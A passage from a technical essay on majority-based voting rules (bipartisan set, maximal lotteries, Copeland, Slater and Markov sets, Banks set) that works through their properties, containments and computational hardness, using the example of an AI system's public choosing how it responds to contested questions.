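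The bipartisan set can be smaller than the minimal covering set, as an example with six options shows. Options 1 to 5 stand in a circle, and each beats the next two. Option 6 beats only 1 and 3.

| Option | Beats |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2, 3 |
| 2 | 3, 4, 6 |
| 3 | 4, 5 |
| 4 | 5, 1, 6 |
| 5 | 1, 2, 6 |
| 6 | 1, 3 |

The optimal mixture gives each of the first five options a probability of one fifth. Each of these options beats two of the other four and loses to two, so it breaks even against the mixture. Option 6 beats two of the five and loses to three, so it loses to the mixture by one fifth of a point on average and is not in the bipartisan set.

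The minimal covering set contains the bipartisan set, so it contains the first five options. It must also contain 6, because none of the five covers it. Only 2, 4 and 5 beat 6, and none of them beats both 1 and 3, which 6 beats.

Whether the group should reject 6 depends on whether several options can defeat it together. A supporter of 6 can answer each of the three options that beat it by pointing to an option that beats that rival but loses to 6. Option 2 loses to 1, and 4 and 5 both lose to 3. But 6 needs different answers for different rivals, and on average it does worse against options 1 to 5 than they do against one another. The average score is the right measure for a party that competes repeatedly, but the case against 6 is weaker for a committee that will choose only once, because no other option does at least as well as 6 in every comparison.

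### A good set, but a misleading set of probabilities

The bipartisan set passes the same four tests as the minimal covering set. It never contains a Pareto-dominated option, because it lies inside the uncovered set. It is stable because a mixture that loses to no option on either of two menus also loses to none on the combined menu, and because the mixture stays optimal when rejected options are withdrawn. It is also composition-consistent, because the mixture divides the total probability of a group of similar options among them as it would if they were the whole menu.

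Monotonicity follows from the uniqueness of the optimal mixture. Suppose an option x in the bipartisan set won one more comparison and dropped out of the set. The new optimal mixture would not use x. If we reversed the extra win, this mixture would score at least as well against x, and its scores against the other options would not change. It would therefore also be optimal for the original comparisons, which is impossible because their only optimal mixture uses x.

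Picking the option with the highest probability narrows the choice further but is not monotonic. In the six-option example, option 1 is one of five equally likely options. Suppose enough people change their minds that 1 now beats 4, and nothing else changes. The optimal mixture then gives options 3 and 5 probability 1/3 each, gives 1, 2 and 6 probability 1/9 each, and leaves out 4. Winning another comparison has therefore removed option 1 from the most likely options.

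This happens because, for each option still in use, the options it beats must have the same total probability as the options that beat it. With 4 gone, only 3 beats 5, while 5 beats 1, 2 and 6, so 3 must be as likely as those three together. The same three options beat 3, and 3 beats only 5, so 5 must also be as likely as the three together. An option can have a high probability because it counters a particular rival, so the probabilities don't measure merit.

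### Counting margins

So far, a party has scored the same for a one-vote win as for a unanimous one. Suppose instead that it scores its option's *majority margin*, the number of people who prefer that option to the opponent's minus the number who prefer the opponent's. An optimal mixture for this game is a *maximal lottery*. No other probability distribution over the options beats it in expected majority margin. If we fix any rival and then draw an option from the lottery, a randomly chosen voter is at least as likely to prefer the drawn option as the rival.

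The literature uses "maximal lottery" for both versions of the game. Brandl, Brandt and Seedig note in *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice* (2015) that Germain Kreweras, who first proposed such lotteries in 1965, counted only wins and losses. In his 1984 study, Peter Fishburn allowed either wins or margins. Economists, mathematicians, political scientists and computer scientists later rediscovered the idea. Below, "maximal lottery" means the version with margins.

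In the assistant example the two versions agree, because every win is by two groups to one. They differ in a cycle with uneven margins. Suppose x beats y by 10 votes, y beats z by 20, and z beats x by 30. If only wins count, each option has a probability of one third. With margins, the calculation is as follows:

- To break even against x, the mixture must offset y's loss of 10 with z's win of 30, so y must be three times as likely as z.
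- To break even against y, it must offset z's loss of 20 with x's win of 10, so x must be twice as likely as z.

The maximal lottery therefore gives x probability one third, y one half and z one sixth. This lottery also breaks even against z. In any three-way cycle, each option's probability is proportional to the margin between the other two.

If y's lead over z grows from 20 to 40, the lottery's probabilities become one half for x, three eighths for y and one eighth for z. Option y is no longer the most likely option because it gained support against z, so picking the most likely option fails to be monotonic here as well.

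A maximal lottery can favor a different option from the one most people would expect from the margins. In the earlier cycle, where x beats y by 80 to 20, y beats z by 65 to 35, and z beats x by 51 to 49, x seemed to have the best claim, yet the lottery gives z a probability of about 65 percent, x about 33 percent and y about 2 percent. Against x, z wins by 2 points and y loses by 60, so z must be 30 times as likely as y for the lottery to break even.

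When an odd number of voters rank all the options strictly, there is exactly one maximal lottery, because every margin is odd and the earlier argument about odd and even weights still applies. With an even number of voters, there may be many. For example, if the only two options tie, every mixture of them is maximal.

Margins also make the lottery sensitive to who votes. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (Khalaf, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with three AI models and two groups of users. Both groups prefer model 1 to model 2 and model 2 to model 3, but English speakers prefer model 1 to model 3, while Spanish speakers prefer model 3 to model 1. Every margin within each group is 60 percentage points.

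| Share of English speakers | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 percent | 38% | 23% | 38% |
| 40 percent | 45% | 9% | 45% |

The same models win the same comparisons in both rows, so a mixture based only on wins would still give each model a probability of one third. That mixture can still change abruptly when a majority reverses. Once English speakers are more than half of the users, model 1 beats both others, and both versions choose it with certainty.

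Khalaf and colleagues propose a *robust lottery*, which maximizes the worst average result across a range of possible populations. They tested it on votes from LMArena, a public site where people compare AI models, with the votes grouped by prompt language. The maximal lottery put all its probability on Gemini 2.5 Pro, while the robust lottery spread it over four models and did better in its worst language group.

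### Two consistency conditions that single out maximal lotteries

Brandl and colleagues proved that maximal lotteries are the only method of their kind that meets two conditions. The first, *population-consistency*, requires that if two separate electorates accept a lottery, the combined electorate also accepts it. Without this condition, the organizer of a vote might change the result by dividing the electorate.

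The second is composition-consistency, applied to probabilities. Suppose a rule gives options A and B probability one half each, and B is then replaced by two versions of itself that everyone ranks next to each other. A must keep its half, and the two versions must divide the other half in the proportions the rule would give them if they were the only options. If those proportions are two to one, the versions receive one third and one sixth.

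A rule that returns a set of options without probabilities can meet both conditions only if it often leaves ties that a slight change in the votes would not break. The conflict reflects an old dispute between Condorcet and Jean-Charles de Borda, who proposed giving options points for their positions in each ranking. Borda's method is population-consistent but can reject a Condorcet winner. In 1978 Peyton Young and Arthur Levenglick proved that no set-valued rule can be population-consistent and always choose only the Condorcet winner when there is one. Maximal lotteries are population-consistent and give a Condorcet winner a probability of one, randomizing only when there isn't one.

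Each condition excludes some plausible alternatives. Picking a voter at random and choosing that voter's favourite option is population-consistent but not composition-consistent. Cubing every margin before solving the game preserves composition-consistency but violates population-consistency.

The theorem does not support the mixture behind the bipartisan set, because counting only wins also violates population-consistency. Suppose that in one electorate x beats y by 10, y beats z by 20, and z beats x by 30. In a second, y beats x by 5, z beats y by 25, and x beats z by 5. Both have a three-way cycle, so a rule that counts only wins selects the even mixture of x, y and z in each. But in the combined electorate, z beats x by 25 and y by 5, so the rule must choose z with certainty. A defense of these methods based on population-consistency therefore has to use the margins.

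*Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice Revisited* (Brandl and Brandt, 2026) extends the theorem from shares of an electorate to electorates with a finite number of voters, and examines its less visible assumptions. One is that when the only voter prefers x to y, the rule does not choose y with certainty. Without this assumption, a rule could reverse everyone's rankings, take the maximal lottery, and still meet the two main conditions. Another is that one additional voter can always break a tie between lotteries. Without it, the rule that accepts every lottery would qualify. The theorem also assumes an unlimited number of possible options. If the number is finite, other rules qualify too, but the lotteries they accept are still approximately maximal.

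Composition-consistency is the more demanding of the two main conditions, because it fixes how near-duplicates divide their probability. Brandl and Brandt show that a defender of maximal lotteries can drop this part and require only that duplicates leave the probabilities of other options unchanged, if the rule must also accept any option that no other option beats. This version applies to rules whose sets of accepted lotteries can be described using fractions alone. Anyone who accepts majority rule and wants protection from duplicates must therefore reject population-consistency or one of the technical assumptions to avoid the conclusion.

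### Arrow's conditions, applied to lotteries

A second justification starts from Arrow's impossibility theorem. Arrow proved that with three or more options, no method of combining individual rankings into a collective ranking can meet all three of these conditions: it respects unanimous preferences, it compares any two options using only people's preferences between those two, and it does not let one person dictate the result.

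Brandl and Brandt (2017), in *Arrovian Aggregation of Convex Preferences*, keep the first two conditions and strengthen the third to equal treatment of all voters. They apply the conditions to lotteries as well as to single options, and they allow collective preferences to contain cycles. Despite the cycles, there is always some lottery to which the group prefers no other. This follows if small changes in a lottery do not reverse a strict preference and if mixing lotteries preserves preferences. The paper proves two results:

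- With at least four options, these conditions are compatible only if each person compares lotteries in one particular way. If we draw an option from each of two lotteries, the person prefers the lottery that is more likely to produce the better of the two.
- With at least five options, the only method that then meets the conditions is to add up everyone's comparisons with equal weight. The lotteries that come out best are exactly the maximal lotteries.

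The first result also shows a drawback of the justification, which ignores how strongly people prefer one option to another. Someone in the first group of the assistant example, who ranks the options a, b, c, d, e, must be indifferent between c for certain and a coin toss between a and d, because each is equally likely to produce the better option. This holds even if the person considers d, a verdict, far worse than a, b and c.

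A person with an orderly ranking can also have cyclic preferences over lotteries. Consider three lotteries:

1. The assistant declines (c) for certain.
2. It surveys the positions (a) with probability 2/5 and gives a verdict (d) with probability 3/5.
3. It asks a question (b) with probability 3/5 and gives a verdict (d) with probability 2/5.

For someone in the first group, the first lottery, which is declining for certain, gives a better outcome than the second with probability 3/5. The second gives a better outcome than the third with probability 10/25 and a worse one with probability 9/25, and otherwise they tie. The third gives a better outcome than the first with probability 3/5. This person therefore prefers the first lottery to the second, the second to the third, and the third to the first.

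Brandl and Brandt reply that cycles are harmless as long as every menu has a best lottery, and they cite experiments in which people did show such preferences. This reply answers the charge of irrationality better than it answers the objection about strength of feeling. If people weigh each outcome by how much they value it, the impossibility holds again, except when each person only divides the options into good and bad. The theorem is therefore most convincing when a group has only rankings to work with.

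The result also applies to dividing a budget. In an example from the same paper, 100 delegates consider four budget proposals. Proposal A beats B by 40 votes, B beats C by 10, and C beats A by 10. The maximal lottery gives A and B one sixth each, C two thirds, and the fourth proposal nothing. The delegates can adopt a budget that mixes A, B and C in these proportions, so they don't have to settle whether a group should make decisions at random. Their preferences over mixtures must still fit the assumption, which rules out, for example, money becoming less useful as a department receives more of it.

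### Approximating a lottery with few options

In a randomly drawn tournament the bipartisan set keeps half of the options on average, so an exact lottery over thousands of options might be too long to use. Charikar, Ramakrishnan and Wang (2025), in *Approximately Dominating Sets in Elections*, proved that an approximate maximal lottery needs only a limited number of options, however many options or voters there are. About π/(8ε²) options are enough to ensure that, on average, at most a share 1/2 + ε of voters prefer any given rival to an option drawn from the lottery. For ε = 0.05, a limit of 55 percent, this is roughly 157 options.

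The proof uses that number of draws from a maximal lottery, allowing repeats and giving each draw equal weight. We can see why this works by laying out one voter's ranking on a line from 0 to 1, with the least preferred option at the left. Each option occupies a segment as long as its probability in the maximal lottery. The position of the segment's left end equals the probability that the voter prefers that option to one drawn from the lottery.

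Drawing an option amounts to choosing a random point on the line. With enough points, the share that falls to the left of any position is close to that position. A standard result in statistics bounds the largest error over all positions at once, so the number of points needed does not depend on the number of options. Averaging over the voters shows that some set of draws works for every rival.

The proof relies on margins and on each voter having a ranking. If only wins count, the number of options needed can grow with the logarithm of the size of the menu, because in some large tournaments every small set of options has an outsider that beats all its members. That outsider scores a full point for each win, however narrow, whereas a narrow win adds little to its score when margins count.

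The guarantee is weak for very short lists. With four options on the list, Charikar and colleagues can ensure only that for every excluded option, the list includes one that at least 22 percent of voters prefer to it.

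## The Copeland and Slater sets

The minimal covering set and the bipartisan set both leave the assistant with a, b and d. Copeland's and Slater's rules often narrow the choice further because they score the options and keep only those with the best score. In the assistant's case, both rules choose only a, the survey of positions.

The *Copeland set* consists of the options that beat the most others. Option a beats three others; b, c and d beat two each; and e beats one. Arthur Copeland proposed the rule in 1951, but Brandt traces equivalent ideas to Ernst Zermelo in 1929 and to Ramon Llull as early as 1283.

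The *Slater set*, which dates from 1961, contains the top option of every ranking of the whole menu that contradicts the fewest majority results. A ranking contradicts a majority result when it places the loser above the winner.

The ranking a, b, c, d, e contradicts only two results, d's win over a and e's win over b. No ranking contradicts fewer, because every ranking contradicts at least one win in the cycle through a, b and d and at least one in the cycle through b, c and e, and these cycles have no comparison in common. No other option can head a ranking with only two contradictions. A ranking contradicts every defeat its top option suffers, and cycles among the remaining options may force more contradictions.

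| Top option | Its defeats | Fewest contradictions among the rest | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| b | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| c | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| d | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| e | 3 | 1 | 4 |

Copeland's rule picks the options that would need the fewest changed results to become a Condorcet winner. Slater's rule picks those that would need the fewest changed results to come first in a ranking without cycles. If a beat d, a would be a Condorcet winner, and if b also beat e, no cycle would remain. The two rules always agree when there are three options (*Which Voting Rules Are More Resilient to Coalitional Manipulation?*, 2026).

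### Most people prefer the verdict to the survey

The second and third groups, two thirds of the public, prefer d (a verdict) to a, so the developers would have to explain to them why the assistant surveys the positions instead. The developers could reply that every option loses to at least one other by the same margin, and that a loses only once.

Supporters of d can reasonably reply that a leads only because it beats both c and e, which the minimal covering set and the bipartisan set exclude. Among a, b and d, each option beats one of the others and loses to the other. Of c and e, b beats only c, and d beats only e. The main dispute about Copeland's rule is whether wins over such excluded options should count.

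### The case for counting wins

Copeland's rule is easy to explain because it picks the player with the most wins. According to *Condorcet-Consistent and Approximately Strategyproof Tournament Rules* (2016), it is by far the most common rule in round-robin sport. *Alternative versions of the global competitive industrial performance ranking* (2016) used it to rank countries whose majority comparisons contained 638 three-way cycles. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes a 2024 proposal for learning from human feedback that starts from Copeland's rule.

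For public elections, where simplicity matters most, Holliday (2025), in *Axiomatizations of a simple Condorcet voting method*, proposes electing the candidate with the most head-to-head wins and breaking ties in favour of the one with the smallest single loss. The tie-break is necessary because, with four candidates and no Condorcet winner, the candidates share six wins and nobody has three, so at least two tie for the most with two each. Elections without a Condorcet winner seem rare in politics. Holliday knows of only two among more than 300 American elections with ranked ballots.

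A Copeland or Slater winner always beats at least half of the other options. A Copeland winner has the most wins, so it has at least the average number, which is half the number of rivals. If the top option in a Slater ranking lost more comparisons than it won, moving it to the bottom would reduce the number of contradictions, which a Slater ranking already minimizes. Both rules choose only from the uncovered set, so they never return a Pareto-dominated option, and both are monotonic.

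*Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting* (2026) adds an argument based on welfare. In its model, people benefit from each option to different degrees, and their rankings reflect those benefits imperfectly. The best option may provide more total benefit than the Copeland winner, but in large electorates the ratio between the two totals has an upper limit. This limit depends only on how closely rankings follow benefits, and rises roughly in proportion to it. For rules that rely mainly on first choices, such as plurality voting, the ratio grows either with the number of options or exponentially with how closely rankings follow benefits.

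Dominique Henriet gave Copeland's rule an axiomatic justification in 1985. Bouyssou, in *A Note on the Sum of Differences Choice Function*, extended it to preferences of varying strength. For a tournament, Copeland's is the only rule that meets these three conditions:

- Renaming the options renames the choice in the same way.
- If a chosen option wins one more comparison, it becomes the only choice.
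- Reversing all the wins in a cycle does not change the choice.

The third condition makes the choice depend only on how many wins each option has. If two tournaments give every option the same number of wins, then each option gains as many wins as it loses when we move from one tournament to the other. The pairwise results that differ therefore form cycles, and reversing those cycles turns the first tournament into the second.

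Now suppose a rule that meets the conditions chose d for the assistant, although a has more wins. We can derive a contradiction in three steps:

1. Option a beats c, c beats d, and d beats a. Reverse this cycle, so that a beats d, d beats c, and c beats a. The rule still chooses d.
2. Let d beat a after all. Option d has gained a win, so it must now be the only choice.
3. Option d now has three wins and a has two, with the other totals unchanged. These are the original totals with a and d exchanged. Since the rule originally chose d, it must now choose a, which contradicts the second step.

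A similar argument excludes any option with fewer wins than another, and options with equal wins must be chosen or rejected together.

The third condition is the weak point. Reversing the cycle replaced d's win over a with a win over c, but under this condition the change makes no difference. Anyone who thinks beating a strong option should count for more can reject the condition.

Sanver and Selçuk (2010), in *A characterization of the Copeland solution*, note that earlier characterizations all relied on reversing cycles, and offer one that does not. If each majority win counts as a step, Copeland winners are the options that reach all the others in the fewest total steps. Option a reaches b, c and e in one step each and d in two, for a total of five. Options b, c and d need six steps each, and e needs eight. This makes Copeland's rule a natural companion to the uncovered set, which limits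 the number of steps to any single rival. Copeland's rule still gives every rival equal weight, however strong or weak.

### A winner that loses to every serious rival

Moulin constructed a 13-option tournament that shows how misleading equal weight can be. Four options (p, q, r and s) are strong, and nine are weak.

- Option p beats all nine weak options but loses to q, r and s.
- Options q, r and s form a cycle. Each beats p, one of the other two, and six of the weak options.

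Option p has nine wins, while q, r and s have eight each, so p is the only Copeland winner. But the uncovered set consists of p, q, r and s, and p loses to the other three, so it is outside both the top cycle of the uncovered set and the Banks set. Moulin proved that 13 is the smallest number of options for which every Copeland winner can be outside the top cycle of the uncovered set.

Moulin found Slater's approach much more appealing. Win counts can be a poor guide to a whole ranking. If five options are numbered around a circle and each beats the next two, all have two wins, so any order is consistent with the win counts. Yet the order 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 contradicts seven of the ten results. *Axiomatic and Erdős-Moon approaches to tournament rankings* (2025) shows that in larger tournaments, a ranking that respects win counts can contradict nearly three quarters of the results. A Slater ranking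 never contradicts more than half, because otherwise the reverse ranking would contradict fewer.

One justification for Slater's rule assumes that there is a true ranking and that each majority result has the same small, independent chance of being wrong. The ranking that contradicts the fewest majority results is then the most likely to be true. This justification makes sense when judges are estimating a fact, but it suits the assistant poorly. Two of the three groups really do prefer a verdict, so the majority for d over a is not an error in measuring what the public wants.

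### The Markov set

Another remedy is to give more credit for beating strong options. Suppose the options play table tennis, with the winner staying at the table and a randomly chosen option challenging next. The *Markov set* consists of the options that hold the table for the largest share of the time in the long run. "Winner stays on" is common at pub pool tables, but official rankings rarely use it, according to *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (2023).

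In the long run, each option must take the table as often as it loses it. Its share of the time, multiplied by the number of options that beat it, therefore equals the combined shares of the options it beats. For a, which loses only to d, this means that its share equals those of b, c and e together. Solving the five equations gives these shares:

| Option | Wins | Share of time at the table |
|---|---|---|
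| a | 3 | 19/49, or 39% |
| d | 2 | 11/49, or 22% |
| b | 2 | 9/49, or 18% |
| c | 2 | 7/49, or 14% |
| e | 1 | 3/49, or 6% |

The Markov set again contains only a, but the shares separate b, c and d, which have two wins each. Option d comes second because it beats a. In Moulin's example, p loses its advantage. Options p, q, r and s each hold the table one seventh of the time, and each weak option holds it one twenty-first of the time.

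Brandt and colleagues note that the method is closely related to Google's PageRank, which ranks a web page highly if other highly ranked pages link to it. In the Markov set, a defeat works like a link from the loser to the winner. *Who Can Win a Single-Elimination Tournament?* (2015) shows that Markov winners also beat at least half of the other options and are always uncovered.

### Withdrawing an option that nobody chose

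Like counting wins, Slater's rule and the Markov set fail the stability test. The table shows what each rule chooses for the assistant after the developers withdraw one option.

| Withdrawn | Copeland | Slater | Markov |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | a | a | a |
| b | a, c, d | a, c, d | a, c, d |
| c | a, d | d | d |
| d | a | a | a |
| e | a, b | a | a |

Removing c, the option to decline, has the most striking effect. When the assistant may decline, Slater's rule selects surveying the positions. When it may not, the rule selects giving a verdict, although nobody's preferences have changed and the rule never chose declining. Without c, the ranking d, a, e, b contradicts only b's win over d, while any ranking with a at the top contradicts at least two results. The Markov set changes in the same way. The minimal covering set and the bipartisan set avoid this because they are stable.

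Copeland's rule can also give a different result when we apply it again to its own winners. Without e, it returns a and b, with two wins each. Applied to just those two, it returns only a, because a beats b. Near-duplicates can also change the Copeland result.

Adding up wins over many rounds can make the effect of a withdrawal even larger. *The Inversion Paradox and Ranking Methods in Tournaments* (2025) proves that under a broad class of ranking methods, including counting wins, removing one player can reverse the order of the rest.

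No scoring formula can combine this decisiveness with stability. Brandt and colleagues proved that no stable tournament solution is more discriminating than the bipartisan set. If a group wants a shorter list than the bipartisan set gives, rejected options will sometimes affect the result.

### Why Slater's rule is hard to compute

Copeland's rule needs only one pass through the results, and finding the Markov shares takes about as long as multiplying two matrices. Slater's rule requires finding the smallest number of results whose reversal removes every cycle, which computer scientists call the minimum feedback arc set problem.

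The problem was known to be NP-hard for networks in general. Alon's *Ranking tournaments* proved that it is still NP-hard for tournaments, where having a result for every pair might have made it easier. Charbit, Thomassé and Yeo (2007) also proved this in *The Minimum Feedback Arc Set Problem is NP-hard for Tournaments*, and Vincent Conitzer found a third proof.

Conitzer's proof turns a logical formula into a tournament, as the proof for the Banks set does. It uses groups of similar options, whose members we can always rank next to one another without adding contradictions. Each variable in the formula has six large groups. Some of these can go in more than one order, with one order meaning "true" and another "false". Each clause has a small group, which causes fewer contradictions if it can go among the groups of a variable whose value makes the clause true. A good enough ranking therefore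 gives a solution to the formula. *Determining a Slater Winner is Complete for Parallel Access to NP* (Lampis, 2021) builds on this proof.

Confirming that an option is a Slater winner is also hard. We can count the contradictions in a ranking with that option on top, but we must also prove that no other ranking has fewer, and no short proof of this is known in general. The exact difficulty of the problem was still an open question in 2016. Lampis has since settled it by showing that the problem is among the hardest that a computer could solve quickly if it could get instant answers to a batch of NP questions, such as whether some ranking has at most one contradiction, at most two, and so on. The result holds even with only seven voters.

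These results describe how the difficulty grows as the menu gets larger, and they don't rule out using Slater's rule on a menu of ordinary size. The hard cases in Lampis's proof are enormous, with groups whose size is roughly the twenty-fifth power of the number of variables and clauses.

For small menus, a computer can extend the calculation in the first table. The number of contradictions in a group's best ranking is the number of defeats the top option suffers within the group, plus the fewest contradictions possible among the rest. The computer can therefore start with the smallest groups and store each answer for use in larger ones. The assistant's five options form 31 groups, 12 form 4,095, and 20 form about a million, which is still easy. Forty options form about a trillion groups, which is impractical without a better method.

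For large menus, a fast method that Claire Kenyon-Mathieu and Warren Schudy published in 2007 can find a ranking whose number of contradictions is within any chosen percentage of the minimum. But a ranking that is nearly the best may have a different option at the top. In the assistant's case, the ranking d, a, b, c, e contradicts three results, only one more than the best ranking, but it puts a verdict first instead of the survey of positions.

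## Which sets contain one another, and how many options each leaves

On the assistant's menu, the rules fall in order from the top cycle, which excludes no options, to three rules that keep only the survey of positions (a).

| Rule | Options it keeps |
|---|---|
| Top cycle | a, b, c, d, e |
| Uncovered set | a, b, c, d |
| Banks set | a, b, c, d |
| Repeated uncovered set | a, b, d |
| Minimal covering set | a, b, d |
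| Minimal extending set | a, b, d |
| Tournament equilibrium set | a, b, d |
| Bipartisan set | a, b, d |
| Copeland set | a |
| Slater set | a |
| Markov set | a |

Only part of this order holds on every menu. On larger menus, the option with the most wins can fall outside the minimal covering set, and the Banks and bipartisan sets can have no options in common.

### Containments that always hold

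- The uncovered set lies inside the top cycle, which also admits options that need more than two wins to reach some rival.
- The Banks set lies inside the uncovered set, because an option that covered one of its members would beat that member's whole cycle-free group.
- The minimal covering set lies inside the uncovered set. Some uncovered option covers each covered one, and still does so on any smaller menu that contains both. The uncovered set is therefore a covering set, so it contains the smallest one.
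- The bipartisan set lies inside the minimal covering set, because the best mixture of a covering set's members is also optimal on the full menu.
- The Copeland set lies inside the uncovered set, because an option that covers another has more wins.
- The Slater set also lies inside the uncovered set.

To prove the last containment, suppose a ranking has y at the top although x covers y, and swap x and y. The new ranking agrees with x's win over y. For any option z between them, the old ranking placed y above z and z above x, and the new one places x above z and z above y. Because x beats everything that y beats, this change never increases the number of contradictions. The new ranking therefore contradicts fewer results than the old one, so the old one was not a Slater ranking.

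The minimal extending set and the tournament equilibrium set lie inside the Banks set, and the Markov set lies inside the uncovered set. Every rule in the table except the top cycle therefore excludes e.

With three options, all these rules agree. With four, they can differ. In the case where the assistant cannot point to sources, the top cycle keeps a, b, c and d, the uncovered set keeps a, b and d, Copeland's rule keeps a and b, and Slater's keeps only a. Seedig (2015), in *Majority Relations and Tournament Solutions*, used a computer to check every tournament with up to ten options, about ten million of them, to find the fewest options at which each pair of rules can choose different sets and the fewest at which those sets can have no option in common. The table combines these results with earlier and later ones for larger menus.

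| Two rules | Fewest options at which they differ | Fewest at which they share no option |
|---|---|---|
| Top cycle, uncovered set | 4 | Never |
| Uncovered set, Banks set | 7 | Never |
| Uncovered set, minimal covering set | 5 | Never |
| Minimal covering set, bipartisan set | 6 | Never |
| Banks set, minimal covering set | 5 | Never |
| Copeland set, Slater set | 4 | 6 |
| Copeland set, minimal covering set | 4 | 8 |
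| Slater set, minimal covering set | 4 | 8 |
| Copeland set, Banks set | 4 | 13 |
| Slater set, Banks set | 4 | Between 11 and 14 |
| Banks set, bipartisan set | 5 | Between 11 and 36 |

### Sets that overlap only in part

The Banks set and the minimal covering set always share at least one option. If every option outside the minimal covering set is removed, any option x in the Banks set of the smaller menu belongs to both sets. It beats every other member of some cycle-free group, and no option in the smaller menu beats the whole group. No removed option does either, because the member of the minimal covering set that covers it would then beat the whole group too. So x is also in the Banks set of the full menu.

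Neither the Banks set nor the minimal covering set always contains the other. For the assistant, the Banks set includes c (declining) and the minimal covering set does not. With eight or more options, the minimal covering set can include an option that the Banks set leaves out. In the earlier seven-option example, option 4 beats only 5, 6 and 7, and it is uncovered but outside the Banks set. If we add an option 8 that beats 1 to 4 and loses to 5, 6 and 7, option 4 is in the minimal covering set but stays outside the Banks set for the same reason as before.

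But the minimal covering set now contains all eight options. Each of the seven options other than 4 beats three of the other six and loses to three, so a lottery that gives the seven equal chances breaks even against each of them. Option 4 loses to this lottery, so the seven form the bipartisan set, which lies inside the minimal covering set. Option 4 is also in the minimal covering set, because every option that beats it loses to 5, 6 or 7 and so cannot cover it. Seedig found that there must be at least ten options before each of the two sets can contain an option that the other lacks.

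The option with the most wins can lie outside the minimal covering set, as w does in this example. Three versions of an option y form a cycle among themselves. Option x beats all three, each of them beats z, and z beats x. Option w also beats all three but loses to x and z. Two more options beat x but lose to z, w and every version of y.

Option w has five wins and no other option has more than four, so Copeland's rule picks w alone. The minimal covering set consists of x, z and the three versions of y. If w is added to those five, x covers w, and if either weak option is added, z covers that option. As in Moulin's 13-option example, the Copeland winner has the most wins because it beats options that the other rule discards.

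Moulin's example is the seven-option example with options 5, 6 and 7 each replaced by three near-duplicates, which makes option 4 the Copeland winner. The Banks set still excludes 4 because it is composition-consistent, so adding near-duplicates of other options cannot bring 4 into it. Hudry proved in 1999 that the Banks set and the set of Copeland winners always share at least one option when the menu has fewer than 13.

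The size of the smallest menu on which the Slater and Banks sets have no options in common is still unknown. *The Banks Set and the Bipartisan Set May Be Disjoint* reports that the first example, from 1991, had 75 options. Later examples had 16 and, in 2010, 14. An exhaustive computer search has ruled out menus of ten or fewer options, so the minimum is between 11 and 14.

### Thirty-six options and no common answer

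The Banks set and the bipartisan set do not always overlap, though this was harder to establish. Laffond, Laslier and Le Breton called the question challenging in 1995. Seedig found a menu of eight options on which each set contains an option the other lacks, but the two still share six. In 2023 Felix Brandt and Florian Grundbacher settled the question with a menu of 36 options, of which nine form the bipartisan set and the other 27 form the Banks set.

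Earlier results had shown that if the Banks set and the bipartisan set could be disjoint, there had to be an example in which they made up the whole menu and the optimal mixture gave every option in the bipartisan set the same probability. In such an example, every option outside the bipartisan set loses to more than half of the options in it. For each cycle-free group within the bipartisan set, some outside option must also beat every member, since otherwise the Banks set would include an option from the bipartisan set. So no cycle-free group can include more than half of the bipartisan set.

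Brandt and Grundbacher arranged nine options in three trios. The options within each trio form a cycle, and so do the trios, with every member of one beating every member of the next. Each option therefore beats four of the others and loses to four. A cycle-free group can't include a whole trio or draw on all three trios, so the largest such groups have two members from each of two trios. There are 27 of these groups, because there are three ways to choose the two trios and nine ways to choose the members. For each group, there is a separate option outside the nine that beats the group's four members and loses to the other five. The even mixture of the nine breaks even against each of its own members and gains a ninth of a point on average against each outsider, so it is optimal.

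A cycle-free group headed by one of the nine may also include outsiders, which complicates the argument. If x is one of the nine, it beats 19 options. Three outsiders, the blockers, beat x and also beat seven of those 19, so only the remaining 12 matter. These 12 consist of one trio from the bipartisan set and three trios of outsiders.

Because of the cycles among the 12, every cycle-free group must leave out one member of the first trio and the whole trio of outsiders that goes with it. Each of the three such combinations has a matching blocker, which loses to that combination and beats the rest of the 12. The blocker matching the combination a group leaves out therefore beats the entire group, including x, so x is not in the Banks set.

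Symmetry completes the proof. We can rename the options so that any of the nine becomes any other without changing any result, so none of the nine is in the Banks set. The 27 outsiders are interchangeable in the same way, so the Banks set contains all of them or none. Since it cannot be empty, it contains all 27. Brandt and Grundbacher found this tournament by hand and checked it by computer. They tried to build a smaller one in the same way but failed.

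Each of the nine options in the bipartisan set beats four of the others and 15 of the outsiders, for 19 wins. Each outsider has 17 wins, and the average is 17.5, so the Banks set contains exactly the options with below-average records. The minimal extending set and the tournament equilibrium set lie inside the Banks set, so they share no options with the bipartisan set either.

The Banks set and the bipartisan set are both monotonic and composition-consistent, and neither ever includes a Pareto-dominated option. Yet they may have no options in common, so a group can't rely on choosing only from the options in both. The minimal covering set doesn't narrow the choice in this example either. It contains the bipartisan set and at least one member of the Banks set, so by symmetry it contains all 36 options.

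The group would have to decide what it wants a choice set to identify. If it uses the amendment procedure and its members look ahead, one of the 27 will win, and none of the nine can. If it wants the options with the broadest majority support, the nine are the better choice, because they have more wins and each of the 27 loses on average to a random draw from them. I don't expect a group to face this exact dilemma, since the two sets always overlap when there are at most ten options and the only known exception was carefully constructed.

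### How far each rule narrows the choice

If a coin toss decides every comparison, most of these rules rarely eliminate any option from a large menu. Fey proved in 2008 that the probability of the Banks set keeping every option approaches one as the menu grows. The same must hold for the uncovered set and the top cycle, since they contain the Banks set. Scott and Fey proved the same result for the minimal covering set in 2012.

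A rough calculation for the uncovered set shows why. If x beats y, then x does not cover y whenever some third option beats x and loses to y. Each third option has a one-in-four chance of doing so. With 50 options, the chance that none of the other 48 does is about one in a million. There are 1,225 pairs, so the chance that some option covers another is roughly one in 800.

The bipartisan set, by contrast, contains half of the options on average. Fisher and Reeves showed in 1995 that it always has an odd number of members, and that every group with an odd number of options is equally likely to be the bipartisan set. With n options, it therefore has k members with probability C(n, k)/2ⁿ⁻¹ when k is odd, where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k options from n. For five options, the probabilities are 5/16 for one member, 10/16 for three and 1/16 for all five, which gives an average of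 2.5.

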